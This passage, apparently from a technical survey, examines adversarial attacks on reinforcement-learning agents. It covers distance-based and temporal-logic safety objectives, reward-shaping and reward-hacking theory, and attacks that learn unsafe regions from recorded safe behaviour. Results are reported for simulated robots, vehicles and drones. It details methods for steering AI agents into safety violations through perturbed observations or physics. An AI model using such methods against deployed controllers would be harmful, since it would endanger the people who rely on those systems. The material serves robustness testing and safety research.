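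Both effects probably contributed to the Ant result. Pham and colleagues show a run in which the robot flips and the episode ends after 440 steps. If this is the run that scored 367, and the undisturbed robot earned its 2,646 evenly over 1,000 steps, then ending the episode at step 440 would alone have reduced the reward to about 1,164. Lost future reward would account for about 1,482 of the attack's total reduction of 2,279, or about two thirds, and the robot would have lost the other 797 before it flipped. Closeness to the unsafe state need not explain all of that 797, because uniform noise of the same size lowered the reward by 982 without steering the robot towards any particular state.

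### When do distance and return rank two runs alike?

A tester who compares several attacks wants the one with the smallest total distance to be the one with the lowest return. For runs of equal length, this is certain if the reward is an increasing linear function of distance, $r=a+b\,d$ with $b>0$, because then

$$\sum_t r_t = aT+b\sum_t d_t,$$

and the return rises and falls with the total distance.

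Not every reward that increases with distance would work. For example, if $r=d^2$, we can compare two runs of two steps each.

| Distances at the two steps | Total distance | Return if $r=d^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.42 |

An attacker who minimises total distance picks the run that touches the unsafe state and then escapes, but the agent earns less in the other run. Squaring the distance gives large distances extra weight, so the reward after the escape more than makes up for the reward lost at the unsafe state. A reward that grows more slowly at large distances has the opposite problem. With $r=\sqrt d$, the attacker picks distances of 1 and 1 over 0 and 2.2 because their total is smaller, but they return 2 instead of 1.48.

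If the reward is continuous and every combination of distances is possible, the rankings by total distance and by return can agree only if the reward is a straight-line function of distance. If we replace distances $p$ and $q$ with two copies of their average, the total distance stays the same. The return must then stay the same too, because otherwise a tiny change to one of the distances would make the two rankings disagree. So $r(p)+r(q)=2\,r\big(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\big)$ for all $p$ and $q$, and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines.

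When an agent earns 1 per step until it fails, its reward is far from a linear function of its distance to the unsafe state. If a failed agent is counted as staying at distance 0 and earning 0, a four-step run with distances 5, 5, 0, 0 has a total distance of 10 and earns 2, while a run with distances 1, 1, 1, 1 has a total distance of only 4 and earns 4. An attacker minimising total distance would therefore keep the agent near the unsafe state, which doesn't reduce its return, rather than make it fail late, which halves its return.

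A weaker condition is often enough. If one run is at least as close to the unsafe state as another at every step, its total reward is no higher, for any reward that increases with distance. The stable agent that starts at 1 satisfies this, since under attack it is closer to 5 than the undisturbed agent at every step after the start. So knowing only that the reward increases with distance can be enough to justify the claim that an attack does harm compared with no attack. Choosing the most harmful of several attacks usually requires knowing more about the reward, because each attack may bring the agent closest at some steps and not at others.

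### Rewarding progress instead of closeness

An attacker that learns by trial and error needs a reward of its own, and a natural idea is to pay it for progress, meaning the amount by which the distance falls at each step. Over an episode the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_t-d_{t+1})=d_0-d_T .$$

The attacker's score depends only on how the episode ends. Tipping the cart's pole to 11 degrees and letting it recover scores the same as doing nothing, and knocking it over at step 20 scores the same as knocking it over at step 400.

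Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this kind of reward for a different purpose. They wanted to add hints to a task's reward, to speed up learning, without changing which policy is best. Their answer, potential-based shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. They prove that this preserves the optimal policy whatever the potential is, and that any other addition may change the optimal policy in some environment.

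*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes as canonical an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for driving towards its goal but no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, reduces the problem to four positions in a row, where each move has a penalty of 1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, one step forward and one step back earns $2-1=1$, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than 100. If moving away also has a penalty of 3, the same round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus. An attacker rewarded for reducing the distance to an unsafe state but not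 penalized for increasing it could likewise learn to rock a pole back and forth indefinitely without making it fall.

Setting $\Phi=-d$ rewards progress and closes this loophole. The total over $T$ steps is then $d_0-\gamma^T d_T$. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) states the general identity for any potential. In a long episode with discounting, the final-distance term approaches zero and every attack scores about $d_0$. This is useful when adding hints to an existing reward, because hints that score every policy alike can't change which one is best, but it is a serious problem for an attacker with no other reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an added reward preserves the ranking of policies, for every possible task reward, exactly when all policies are optimal under the added reward alone. An attacker who has only such a reward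 therefore has no reason to prefer one attack to another.

In practice, episodes are short enough for the final distance to matter. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that ending an episode in a state with non-zero potential can change the optimal policy, which is a problem in ordinary training. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. An attacker who relies on progress alone should not do this, because the final distance is all that is left of the objective.

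A small change to the formula makes a surprisingly big difference. If the attacker receives the plain decrease $d_t-d_{t+1}$ and discounts it over a long episode, the intermediate distances no longer cancel, and the total is

$$d_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}d_t .$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the discounted total distance, so the attacker is once again rewarded for staying close throughout.

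The shaping theorem does not justify replacing the reward with distance. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee covers adding a term to the task reward, but not substituting something else for it. Shaping theory does suggest what a good distance would look like. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, since learning then becomes easy. For a grid world where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Klassen's slides estimate the steps still needed as the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. The attacker's counterpart to the optimal value function is $\tilde V$, the return that the agent can expect under the strongest attack. Distance is a good guide for an attacker to the extent that it rises and falls with $\tilde V$.

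### Could distance fall while return rises?

So far the comparison has been between individual runs. Policies and attacks often involve chance, so what matters is the expected total, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when one expected total can safely stand in for another. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders:

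$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and improving one can never worsen the other. For an attack, let $J_1$ be the expected total distance and $J_2$ the agent's expected return. If the pair is unhackable, no change to the attack can lower the distance and raise the return.

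Their main theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, this means that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can all change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same score.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, which measure how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Starting from one policy, the changes in visit counts that leave $J_1$ unchanged form a flat surface, and so do those that leave $J_2$ unchanged. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and some changes between them raise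 one return and lower the other. If the policies can vary in every direction, some policy makes such a change. The surfaces must therefore coincide if no policy is to raise one return while lowering the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of policies if the robot can only clean a room or not clean it, but it can once the robot has more options, such as cleaning a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic always and the bedroom a tenth of the time scores 1.1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

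A bounded attack also has limited options, but a small budget does not guarantee that distance is a safe proxy for reward. The set of agent policies that an attack can induce often contains no open subset. For example, when the cart's pole leans far to one side, no false reading within the budget changes the push, so the probability of that push cannot vary. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets without an open subset allow a safe proxy.

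But the attacker has its own decision problem, where the actions are the permitted false readings. A smaller budget leaves fewer readings, but an attacker that can choose among them at random can still give them any probabilities, so the set of all its strategies contains an open set. The theorem therefore applies if there are finitely many states and readings. Distance is then safe only if it ranks every strategy exactly as the return does, or if one of the two totals is the same for every strategy. A total can be the same for every strategy when the budget is too small to change any of the agent's actions, but then the attack achieves nothing. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar result for policies that score nearly the best possible and for policies that are nearly deterministic, so neither of these restrictions makes an imperfect proxy safe.

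*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites an earlier result that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that leaves its expected value unchanged. This is the equivalent for policies of the straight-line rule for single runs. These three operations are unlikely to turn a reward for running speed, with a penalty for effort, into distance from a fallen posture, so the two probably rank some policies differently.

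By contrast, attackers who never randomise have only finitely many strategies when there are finitely many states and readings. For finite sets of strategies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has some non-trivial proxy that is safe without being equivalent. The theorem doesn't show that distance is such a proxy, and the runs with distances (0, 2) and (1.1, 1.1) show that it may not be.

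The theorem doesn't cover the continuous states of real robots, but similar reasoning works with gradients. For any attack that leaves some of the budget unused, take the gradients of the total distance and the return with respect to the false readings. Unless the two gradients point in the same direction, some small change to the false readings lowers the distance and raises the return.

However, the standard is stricter than an attacker needs. The attacker uses only the attack that scores best on distance, so how distance ranks the others doesn't matter. With a small budget that caps the change to each observed number separately, effects are nearly linear, and the best attack usually moves each number by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope. Distance and return then lead to the same attack whenever their slopes agree in sign for every number, even if the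 slopes differ in size. For the agent that starts at 1 on the line and earns the fading reward, $-0.4$ is the best choice under both objectives at every step. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a milder test that suits bounded attacks better. It checks whether the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy's usual behaviour. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a worse true result than the base policy. For an attack, the natural base is no attack at all, so an attack fails the test if the agent earns more under it than without it. The Ant attack passes easily. The result is less clear for the agent that starts at $-1$ on the line, because the attack at first moves it towards zero faster. With the fading reward, this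 agent earns more under attack in episodes of up to four steps and less in longer ones.

Passing this milder test shows that the attack does harm, but not that it does as much harm as the budget allows. Skalse and colleagues worry less about behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but well on the true objective, because optimising the proxy is unlikely to find it. For a tester, missing such behaviour is the more serious problem, because it corresponds to an attack that greatly lowers the agent's reward without bringing it near the unsafe state. In the Walker2d task, where the reward-aware baseline outperformed the distance-based attack at small budgets, a tester who relied on distance alone would have overestimated the agents' robustness.

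## Who decides which states are unsafe, and how is distance measured?

Someone has to specify the unsafe state before a distance attack can start. Researchers often choose it from what they know about the task. Pham and colleagues write, "Currently, we do not have a general procedure to specify this target observation." Others take the state from recorded data or from a written safety rule. These methods require different kinds of knowledge, and some require the reward that distance was meant to replace.

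### Targets chosen by hand

Pham and colleagues attack robots that observe their own position, orientation and velocities. The researchers make a target by setting one or two of these numbers to zero.

| Task | Number set to zero | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Height of the torso | The episode ends when the robot falls below a certain height |
| HalfCheetah | Forward velocity | The robot's goal is to run as fast as possible |
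| Ant | Both horizontal velocities | The robot can move freely across a flat plane |

Only the Walker2d target describes a failure. The HalfCheetah and Ant targets are zero velocity, and a robot standing still is not unsafe. Standing still is a bad outcome only because these robots earn reward by moving, so whoever chose the targets already knew roughly what the reward was.

For HalfCheetah, the attack can do without the reward formula because the target contains almost the same information. Pham and colleagues expect the reward to be proportional to the forward velocity $v$, say $r=bv$ with $b>0$. While the robot runs forwards, its distance from the target is also $v$, so its return is $b$ times its total distance from the target. This is the linear case from the previous section, in which total distance and return rank all runs in the same order.

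When the robot moves backwards, a smaller distance no longer means a lower reward. At $v=-1$ the reward is $-b$, which is lower than the reward for standing still, but the distance is 1, the same as at $v=1$. An attacker who minimises distance therefore tries to stop the robot, while one who knew the reward would try to make it run backwards.

The Ant target has no entry for the robot's orientation, but the attack made the robot flip over. If that run used the hand-chosen target, the flip and the reward lost when the episode ended early were both by-products of slowing the robot down. That lost reward was about two thirds of the damage, by the estimate above.

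Walker2d is the only task whose target is a real failure, and the reward-aware baseline did better on it at small budgets. One task is not enough to establish why, but torso height is a poor guide to walking speed, so an attack that lowers the torso slightly without toppling the robot may reduce its reward very little.

### Targets taken from recorded data

Pham and colleagues also propose a way to find the target without expert knowledge. They take the lowest-reward transition among those recorded for the dynamics model and use the state it led to as $s_{\text{fail}}$.

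On the simulated robots, the recorded targets matched or beat the hand-chosen ones when the attacker disturbed one agent. When the attacker disturbed two Ant agents, the recorded target did better at every budget. With one Ant agent disturbed at $\varepsilon=0.05$, the attack reduced reward on average 1.42 times as much as the reward-aware baseline in the earlier version of the paper, and 1.66 times as much in the later version. The recorded targets may explain some of this improvement, but Pham and colleagues do not say which kind of target produced the later figure.

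A recorded state may work better because it is a complete state that the robot has been in, so its joint angles and speeds fit together. A target made by writing zeros into an observation might describe a posture the robot can never reach.

The method matters most where no expert target exists. Pham and colleagues tested it on a particle task, a simple simulation of several moving agents, because they did not know enough about its states to choose a target by hand. The recorded target did only slightly better than random noise with two agents under attack, but much better with three. Noise is the useful comparison here because the reward-aware baseline performed poorly, as its hostile policy never learned to lower the team's reward.

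The method needs a reward value for every recorded transition. Pham and colleagues list the algorithm's input as states, actions and next states, but the algorithm first sorts the transitions by reward. The method therefore addresses only the case where the attacker doesn't know the reward formula, and an attacker who can see the reward values could use a reward-aware attack instead.

Choosing the state with the lowest recorded reward can also yield a useless state. With the flat cart-pole reward, all the recorded transitions tie for lowest, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Under Gymnasium's other version of the reward, which penalises only the failing step, the method would pick a fallen pole or a cart that has left the track. In tasks that penalise effort, the lowest reward could come from a violent movement that led to a good position. And because the method uses the reward for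 a single step, it can miss a state that has a high reward now but makes a fall unavoidable.

### Rules turned into numbers

An attacker can instead start from a safety rule, such as "the robot's centre of mass must stay above 0.5 metres". Such a rule separates all safe states from all unsafe ones without referring to the task reward, and the developer or a regulator may have written it already. To use the rule in an attack, however, the attacker needs to know how close the agent is to breaking it, as well as whether it has been broken.

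*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) converts rules into a safety score that is positive when the agent keeps the rule. If a robot's height must stay above 0.5 metres, for example, the score is its height minus 0.5. When two rules are combined, the score is the smaller of the two if both must hold and the larger if either is enough. A whole run is given the lowest score reached during it, so a robot whose height goes from 0.8 to 0.6 and back up to 0.9 metres scores 0.1.

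Xiong and colleagues' attacker changes the robot's real state instead of its observation. It takes a safe run, shifts the state slightly at some point, as a bump in the ground might, and lets the policy continue from there. It searches for the shift with the lowest safety score using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next shift. The attacker must be able to run the policy and a simulator, but doesn't need gradients.

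The search caused violations more often than random shifts did for all 20 controllers tested, though the margin varied widely. The violation rate rose from 1.47 to 11.78 percent for one Ant controller and from 0.01 to 2.60 percent for a simulated F-16 jet, but only from 1.71 to 1.97 percent for one controller of a hopping robot. This comparison with random shifts shows that the score is a useful guide, but not that it is the best one.

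Signal temporal logic extends the same idea to rules about time, such as "always stay below the limit" or "eventually reach the goal". Its main measure of closeness goes back to a 2009 paper by Fainekos and Pappas. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines this measure, the robustness degree, as how much one could disturb a run before it switched between keeping and breaking the rule. Computing this exactly would mean searching through all the runs that keep the rule, so in practice researchers build up a robustness value from the parts of the rule:

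$$\rho\big(f(s)<c\big)=c-f(s),\qquad \rho(\varphi_1\text{ and }\varphi_2)=\min\big(\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)\big),\qquad \rho(\text{always }\varphi)=\min_t\,\rho_t(\varphi).$$

Here $f(s)$ is a measured quantity, $c$ is its limit, and $\rho_t(\varphi)$ is the robustness value of $\varphi$ at time $t$. "Or" and "eventually" use a maximum instead of a minimum, and "not" reverses the sign. The result is a signed margin that is positive when the run keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it (*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, 2019).

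### A speed limit

In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack a simulated swimming robot that should move as fast as possible while staying below 0.2282 metres per second. The rule for its speed $v$ is "always $v<0.2282$", and the margin at each step is $0.2282-v$. Suppose the swimmer has the following speeds with and without an attack.

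| Step | Speed, no attack | Margin | Speed, attacked | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0282 | 0.200 | 0.0282 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.0182 | 0.215 | 0.0132 |
| 3 | 0.220 | 0.0082 | 0.230 | −0.0018 |
| 4 | 0.215 | 0.0132 | 0.226 | 0.0022 |
| Whole run | | 0.0082 | | −0.0018 |

The attacked run breaks the rule at step 3, and slowing down at step 4 does not repair it. To cause a violation, the attacker had to raise the speed at some step enough to remove the whole margin. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) generalizes this. If the measured quantities change at a limited rate with the state, so does the margin, with the size of a disturbance measured by its largest value at any moment. A small disturbance therefore cannot make the margin jump, which helps an attacker following a gradient.

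In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the attacker does not know the true speed limit. The researchers write the form of the rule by hand and estimate its parameters from 100 recorded runs, which gives a limit of 0.2265. A run that peaks at 0.2270 would then have an estimated margin of −0.0005 but a true margin of 0.0012, so the attacker would count a violation that had not happened.

Minimising this margin makes the swimmer go faster, and because its task rewards speed, the attack can raise its return until it breaks the speed limit. Pham and colleagues' HalfCheetah attack also targets speed, but it slows the robot down to reduce its reward. A rule clearly defines the unsafe region for the attacker, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent earns less there.

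### Attacking the rule that trained the agent

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) describes an observation attack, first presented at a conference in 2024, that uses the temporal-logic margin as its objective. At each step, the attacker finds the action that would most reduce the safety margin, then searches within its budget for a false reading that makes the policy take an action close to that one. In one task, a simulated vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding three circular hazards. Its safety margin is the distance to the centre of the nearest hazard minus that hazard's radius.

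Without an attack, the vehicle broke the safety rule in fewer than 2 percent of runs. At $\varepsilon=0.10$, an attacker who knew the policy and the dynamics raised this to 45 percent, and one who knew neither raised it to 20.8 percent. The best of three existing attacks raised it to 7.2 percent. The advantage over existing attacks was much smaller in some other tasks. For a simulated motor at $\varepsilon=0.15$, the attacker who knew neither the policy nor the dynamics caused violations in 22.4 percent of runs, compared with 21.2 percent for the best existing attack.

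Jiang and colleagues explain why lowering the reward can be a poor way to cause a violation. They train the agent with the margin of a combined rule, "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the hazards", as its reward. This combined margin is the smaller of the goal margin and the hazard margin. If the vehicle is 3 units from the centre of a goal of radius 0.3, its goal margin is −2.7. If it is also 0.5 units outside the nearest hazard, the combined margin is −2.7, and pushing the vehicle to within 0.1 units of the hazard does not change it. An attacker who tries to lower the combined margin will therefore push the vehicle away from the goal and ignore the hazard.

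This argument depends on the form of the reward. Many safe-learning methods instead subtract a penalty for safety violations from the task reward, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that reward-lowering attacks do better against those methods. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole formula used in training. The agent's reward is that formula's margin, so the attacker also knows the reward. The experiments support attacking the safety part of a known objective, but they do not test what an attacker can do when the reward is hidden.

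Turning a task into rules can also change the task. In another benchmark, a car originally earns reward for driving fast around a circle. Jiang and colleagues could not express this in temporal logic, so they replaced it with a minimum speed for the car to reach. Someone had to choose that speed, much as Pham and colleagues had to choose their targets.

Testers can use existing safety rules instead of writing their own. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) takes formal rules for safe driving and searches for simulated traffic situations in which a vehicle breaks them. In *Stealthy attacks formalized as STL formulas for Falsification of CPS Security*, Chandratre, Hernandez Acosta and colleagues apply the same kind of search to attacks on control systems. They write the security requirements in signal temporal logic (STL) and do not need to know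 the system's dynamics or algorithms.

### Steering towards a pose or a goal

Some attackers pick a particular outcome and measure the distance to it. Xiao and colleagues change the physics of the environment so that the agent ends up in a target pose, such as a hopping robot turned over or a car off the road, at a chosen time. They vary the robot's mass and inertia, or the road's friction and bumps, by up to 10 percent. A second learning agent proposes the changes and receives a reward of one divided by the Euclidean distance to the target pose.

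| Task | Distance reached by random search | Distance reached by the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS driving simulator | 25.02 | 22.75 |

The learned attack matched the target almost exactly for the hopping robot, but in the driving simulator it ended only 9 percent closer to the target than random search did. It is hard to tell whether a distance of 22.75 is a near miss or a complete failure without knowing how far from the target an undisturbed car would be. Distances also can't be compared across tasks, because their states contain different quantities.

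The form of the attacker's reward may have contributed to this pattern. The reward is one divided by distance, so moving from 0.02 to 0.01 away adds 50, while moving from 25 to 20 away adds only 0.01. A learning attacker therefore gets very little extra reward for reducing the distance until it is already small.

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) steer simulated vehicles towards a false goal by altering their actions. The attacker receives the progress reward from the previous section when the vehicle approaches the false goal, a bonus if it arrives there, and a penalty if it reaches its real goal.

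The vehicle's observations stay correct, so it can counteract each disturbance at the next step. The attack still worked well on the simpler of two vehicles. When the attacker saw only the vehicle's actions and the distance to the false goal, and the goals were at least 1.5 units apart, this vehicle reached the false goal 11.3 times per episode on average and its real goal 0.58 times. The other vehicle, a simulated car, reached the false goal 4.76 times and its real goal 3.92 times. Attackers that also received the vehicle's observations did worse, probably because they were harder to train.

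The false goals were random positions, not dangerous ones, so these experiments measure how well an attacker can control the vehicle. They would measure safety only if someone placed the false goal inside a hazard.

### What goes into the distance?

An attacker who has chosen what to steer towards must still decide how to measure closeness to it. The attacks above use quite different measures.

| Attack | What the agent approaches | What the attacker measures |
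|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | One state, chosen by hand or from data | Distance at the predicted next step |
| Xiao and colleagues | One pose | Euclidean distance at a chosen time |
| Lee and colleagues | One position | Fall in distance at each step |
| Xiong and colleagues | Any state that breaks a rule | Safety score at the worst moment of the run |
| Jiang and colleagues | Any state that breaks a rule | Safety margin at the next step |

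A single target state can be misleading because it includes values that have nothing to do with the danger. Suppose the target for the cart-pole task is a pole at 12 degrees with everything else at zero. A pole at 11 degrees that is swinging outwards at 1 radian per second is about to fall, but its speed puts it at a Euclidean distance of 1.0 from the target. An upright, motionless pole is safe, yet its distance is only 0.21 (12 degrees in radians), which makes it almost five times closer to the target than the falling pole.

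Defining the unsafe states as a region avoids the problem. If the region includes every state with the pole at 12 degrees or more, regardless of the other values, the falling pole is 0.017 away and the upright one is still 0.21 away. A region can also lie on both sides of the agent. In the earlier example on a line, steering the agent towards 5 from a starting position of −1 raised its reward. If the unsafe region is every position at least 5 from zero, the distance becomes $5-|x|$. The attacker then pushes the agent to −0.7, where its reward is 0.86, compared with 0.9 without an attack.

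Comparing only the coordinates that define the danger also has a drawback. If distance is measured by angle alone, a pole at 11 degrees is equally close to failure whether it is swinging outwards or back towards upright. An attacker who predicts a step or more ahead can recover some of the missing information about direction, because a pole swinging outwards will soon be at a different angle from one swinging back.

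The norm determines how gaps in several coordinates combine into one distance. For example, it determines whether a state that differs from the target by 3 in one coordinate is closer than a state that differs by 2 in each of two coordinates.

| Gaps | Sum of the gaps | Euclidean distance | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

The first state is closer under the sum, and the second is closer under the other two norms. An attacker who uses the largest gap gains nothing from shrinking any other gap, while Euclidean distance counts every gap but gives large ones more weight. The norm that measures distance can differ from the norm that limits the attacker's budget. For example, an attacker could cap the change to each sensor reading separately and still use Euclidean distance to measure how close the robot is to falling.

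Weights determine how much each coordinate counts. A weighted Euclidean distance between a state $s$ and a target $u$ is

$$d_w(s,u)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-u_i)^2},$$

and setting $w_i=0$ removes coordinate $i$ altogether. Leaving the weights out is also a choice, because it treats a gap of one metre as equal to a gap of one radian or one metre per second. A badly scaled coordinate can then dominate the distance and misdirect the attack.

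Rules that combine several limits need weights as well, and different valid weights can produce different attacks. The swimmer must also stay within 1 metre of its centre line. If it is moving at 0.2 metres per second and is 0.9 metres from the line, its margins are 0.0282 for speed and 0.1 for position. The speed margin is smaller, so the attacker tries to make the swimmer go faster. If we instead divide each margin by its limit, 12 percent of the speed limit remains but only 10 percent of the position limit, so the attacker tries to push the swimmer sideways.

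Finally, the attacker has to decide at which time steps to measure distance. Looking only at the next step can be short-sighted. At every step, Pham and colleagues chose the set of agents whose disturbance would bring the predicted next state closest to the target. In most cases, this did less damage than disturbing the best fixed set of agents throughout.

Most temporal-logic margins score a run by its worst moment, so they ignore how long a violation lasts. A swimmer that reaches 0.24 metres per second for one step has the same margin as one that stays at 0.24 for 500 steps, although a count of violations would give 1 and 500. An average over time separates these two runs, but a plain average can hide a short violation among many safe steps.

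The margin can also be measured in time. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses time robustness, which for a simple condition is how long the condition will stay true. When the condition is that the cart and pole are both within their limits, time robustness is the number of steps left before failure, which equals the return the agent has yet to collect. It therefore matches the flat reward much better than distance does, but it is just as hard to follow with a gradient as that reward.

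## Can the unsafe region be learned from recorded behaviour?

The attack on the swimming robot used recorded runs to estimate the speed limit, but someone still had to specify that the rule was about speed. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, Fan and colleagues drop that requirement too. Their attacker has no rule or list of unsafe states, only 20 recordings of an agent behaving safely, and must infer from these what the agent is avoiding.

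### How safe recordings reveal what is unsafe

Recordings of safe behaviour contain hardly any unsafe states, and a state's absence is weak evidence that it is unsafe unless the agent had a reason to go there. One of the test tasks rewards a car for driving round a circle, but counts a violation for each step the car spends more than 6 units to either side of the centre. If the circle extends past those boundaries, a car trained only to maximise the reward would cross them. The recorded car turns back, which suggests a hidden constraint.

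*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject as using recordings of expert agents' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they obey. In outline, the attacker trains an agent, called the learner, to earn the task reward in a copy of the environment. The attacker then trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's, producing a score $\hat c(s)$ that is high for states the learner visits and the expert does not. Next, the attacker retrains the learner with a penalty for high-scoring states, and alternates between training the network and the learner until the learner behaves much like the expert.

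Suppose the attacker uses a network to compare 100 of the expert's states with 100 from the learner's early runs. For each state, the best possible network would output the fraction of visits made by the learner.

| Distance from the centre | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 4 to 6 | 40 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Over 6 | 0 | 30 | 1.00 |

The score jumps at 6, although nobody told the attacker about the limit.

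If the expert merely prefers to stay inside the circle, the score will wrongly mark the outside as unsafe. The method also learns less about states that are both dangerous and unrewarding, such as a car lying on its roof, because a competent learner avoids them to earn reward and so neither set of runs contains them.

### The score takes the place of distance

The attacker now solves almost the same problem as Pham and colleagues, but maximises the score instead of minimising the distance to a chosen state:

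$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \hat c\big(f(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t+\delta))\big).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is an imitation of the victim's policy, learned in the same training process as the score, and $f$ is a dynamics model fitted to the recordings. The attacker finds the alteration by following the gradient of the score back through both models, without querying the victim.

This formula contains no reward, but the attack is not reward-free. The learner needs task rewards, which it collects in the matching environment. Without them, nothing would lead it away from the expert's path, and the two sets of states would not differ usefully. The attack therefore counts as reward-aware under the definition given at the start, even though the victim's own rewards stay hidden. The attacker does not need the safety cost, which Fan and colleagues use only to measure the results. The attack therefore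 suits a tester who can score the task but has not been told the safety limits.

### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks in the Bullet physics simulator and on one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In the Bullet tasks, a car or a drone follows a circle or runs down a corridor. They ran 50 episodes at each of three budgets for each task. The safety cost is essentially the number of steps with a violation.

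| Task | What counts as a violation | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest budget | Cost at largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| CarRun | Leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | Leaving the corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
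| MetaDrive | Speeding | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

Bullet episodes last at most 300 steps, so at the largest budget the agents in the two corridor tasks broke a rule in about 85 percent of steps. The effect was far smaller in MetaDrive, with about 12 violations per episode of up to 1,001 steps.

The attack caused more safety cost than every baseline with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions. This is a weak test, because in simulation those baselines were all forms of random noise. Two attacks that use the victim's own critics provide a harder comparison. One searches for alterations that raise the predicted safety cost, and the other for alterations that raise the predicted reward. The attack using the learned score beat both in 7 conditions, including all three in MetaDrive.

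Random noise did more damage than the attack in the remaining three conditions, which were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller ones. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its contribution, helps locate the fault. Fan and colleagues retrained the score after shuffling the labels marking states as the expert's or the learner's. The network and its training stayed the same, but the score no longer carried any information about what the expert avoids. At $\varepsilon=0.10$, attacks using the real score caused between 1.4 and 4.6 times as much safety cost as attacks using the shuffled ones, depending on the task.

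For this test, however, the attacker used gradients through the victim's actual policy instead of an imitation. On DroneRun, the attack with the real score produced a cost of 267, compared with 66 at the same budget when the attacker used its imitation. The score was evidently good enough there, and the imitation was the weak point. On CarCircle the costs were almost the same, 101 and 97.

Some of these attacks would look like failures if judged by the agent's return. In MetaDrive the return never fell by more than 4 percent. On DroneRun the attack with the largest budget caused the most violations but reduced the return least, from 1,137 to 964, compared with 829 at the smallest budget. An agent that speeds breaks the rule but does not necessarily do worse at its task.

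Total safety cost can also be misleading. As the budget on DroneCircle rises from 0.01 to 0.20, violations per step rise from 0.092 to 0.264. But the share of episodes that end early rises from 4 to 94 percent, and a drone that has crashed commits no further violations. The total therefore starts to fall at larger budgets, and the main results show this task only over the range where the total rises.

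### Could the attacker just push the agent away from normal?

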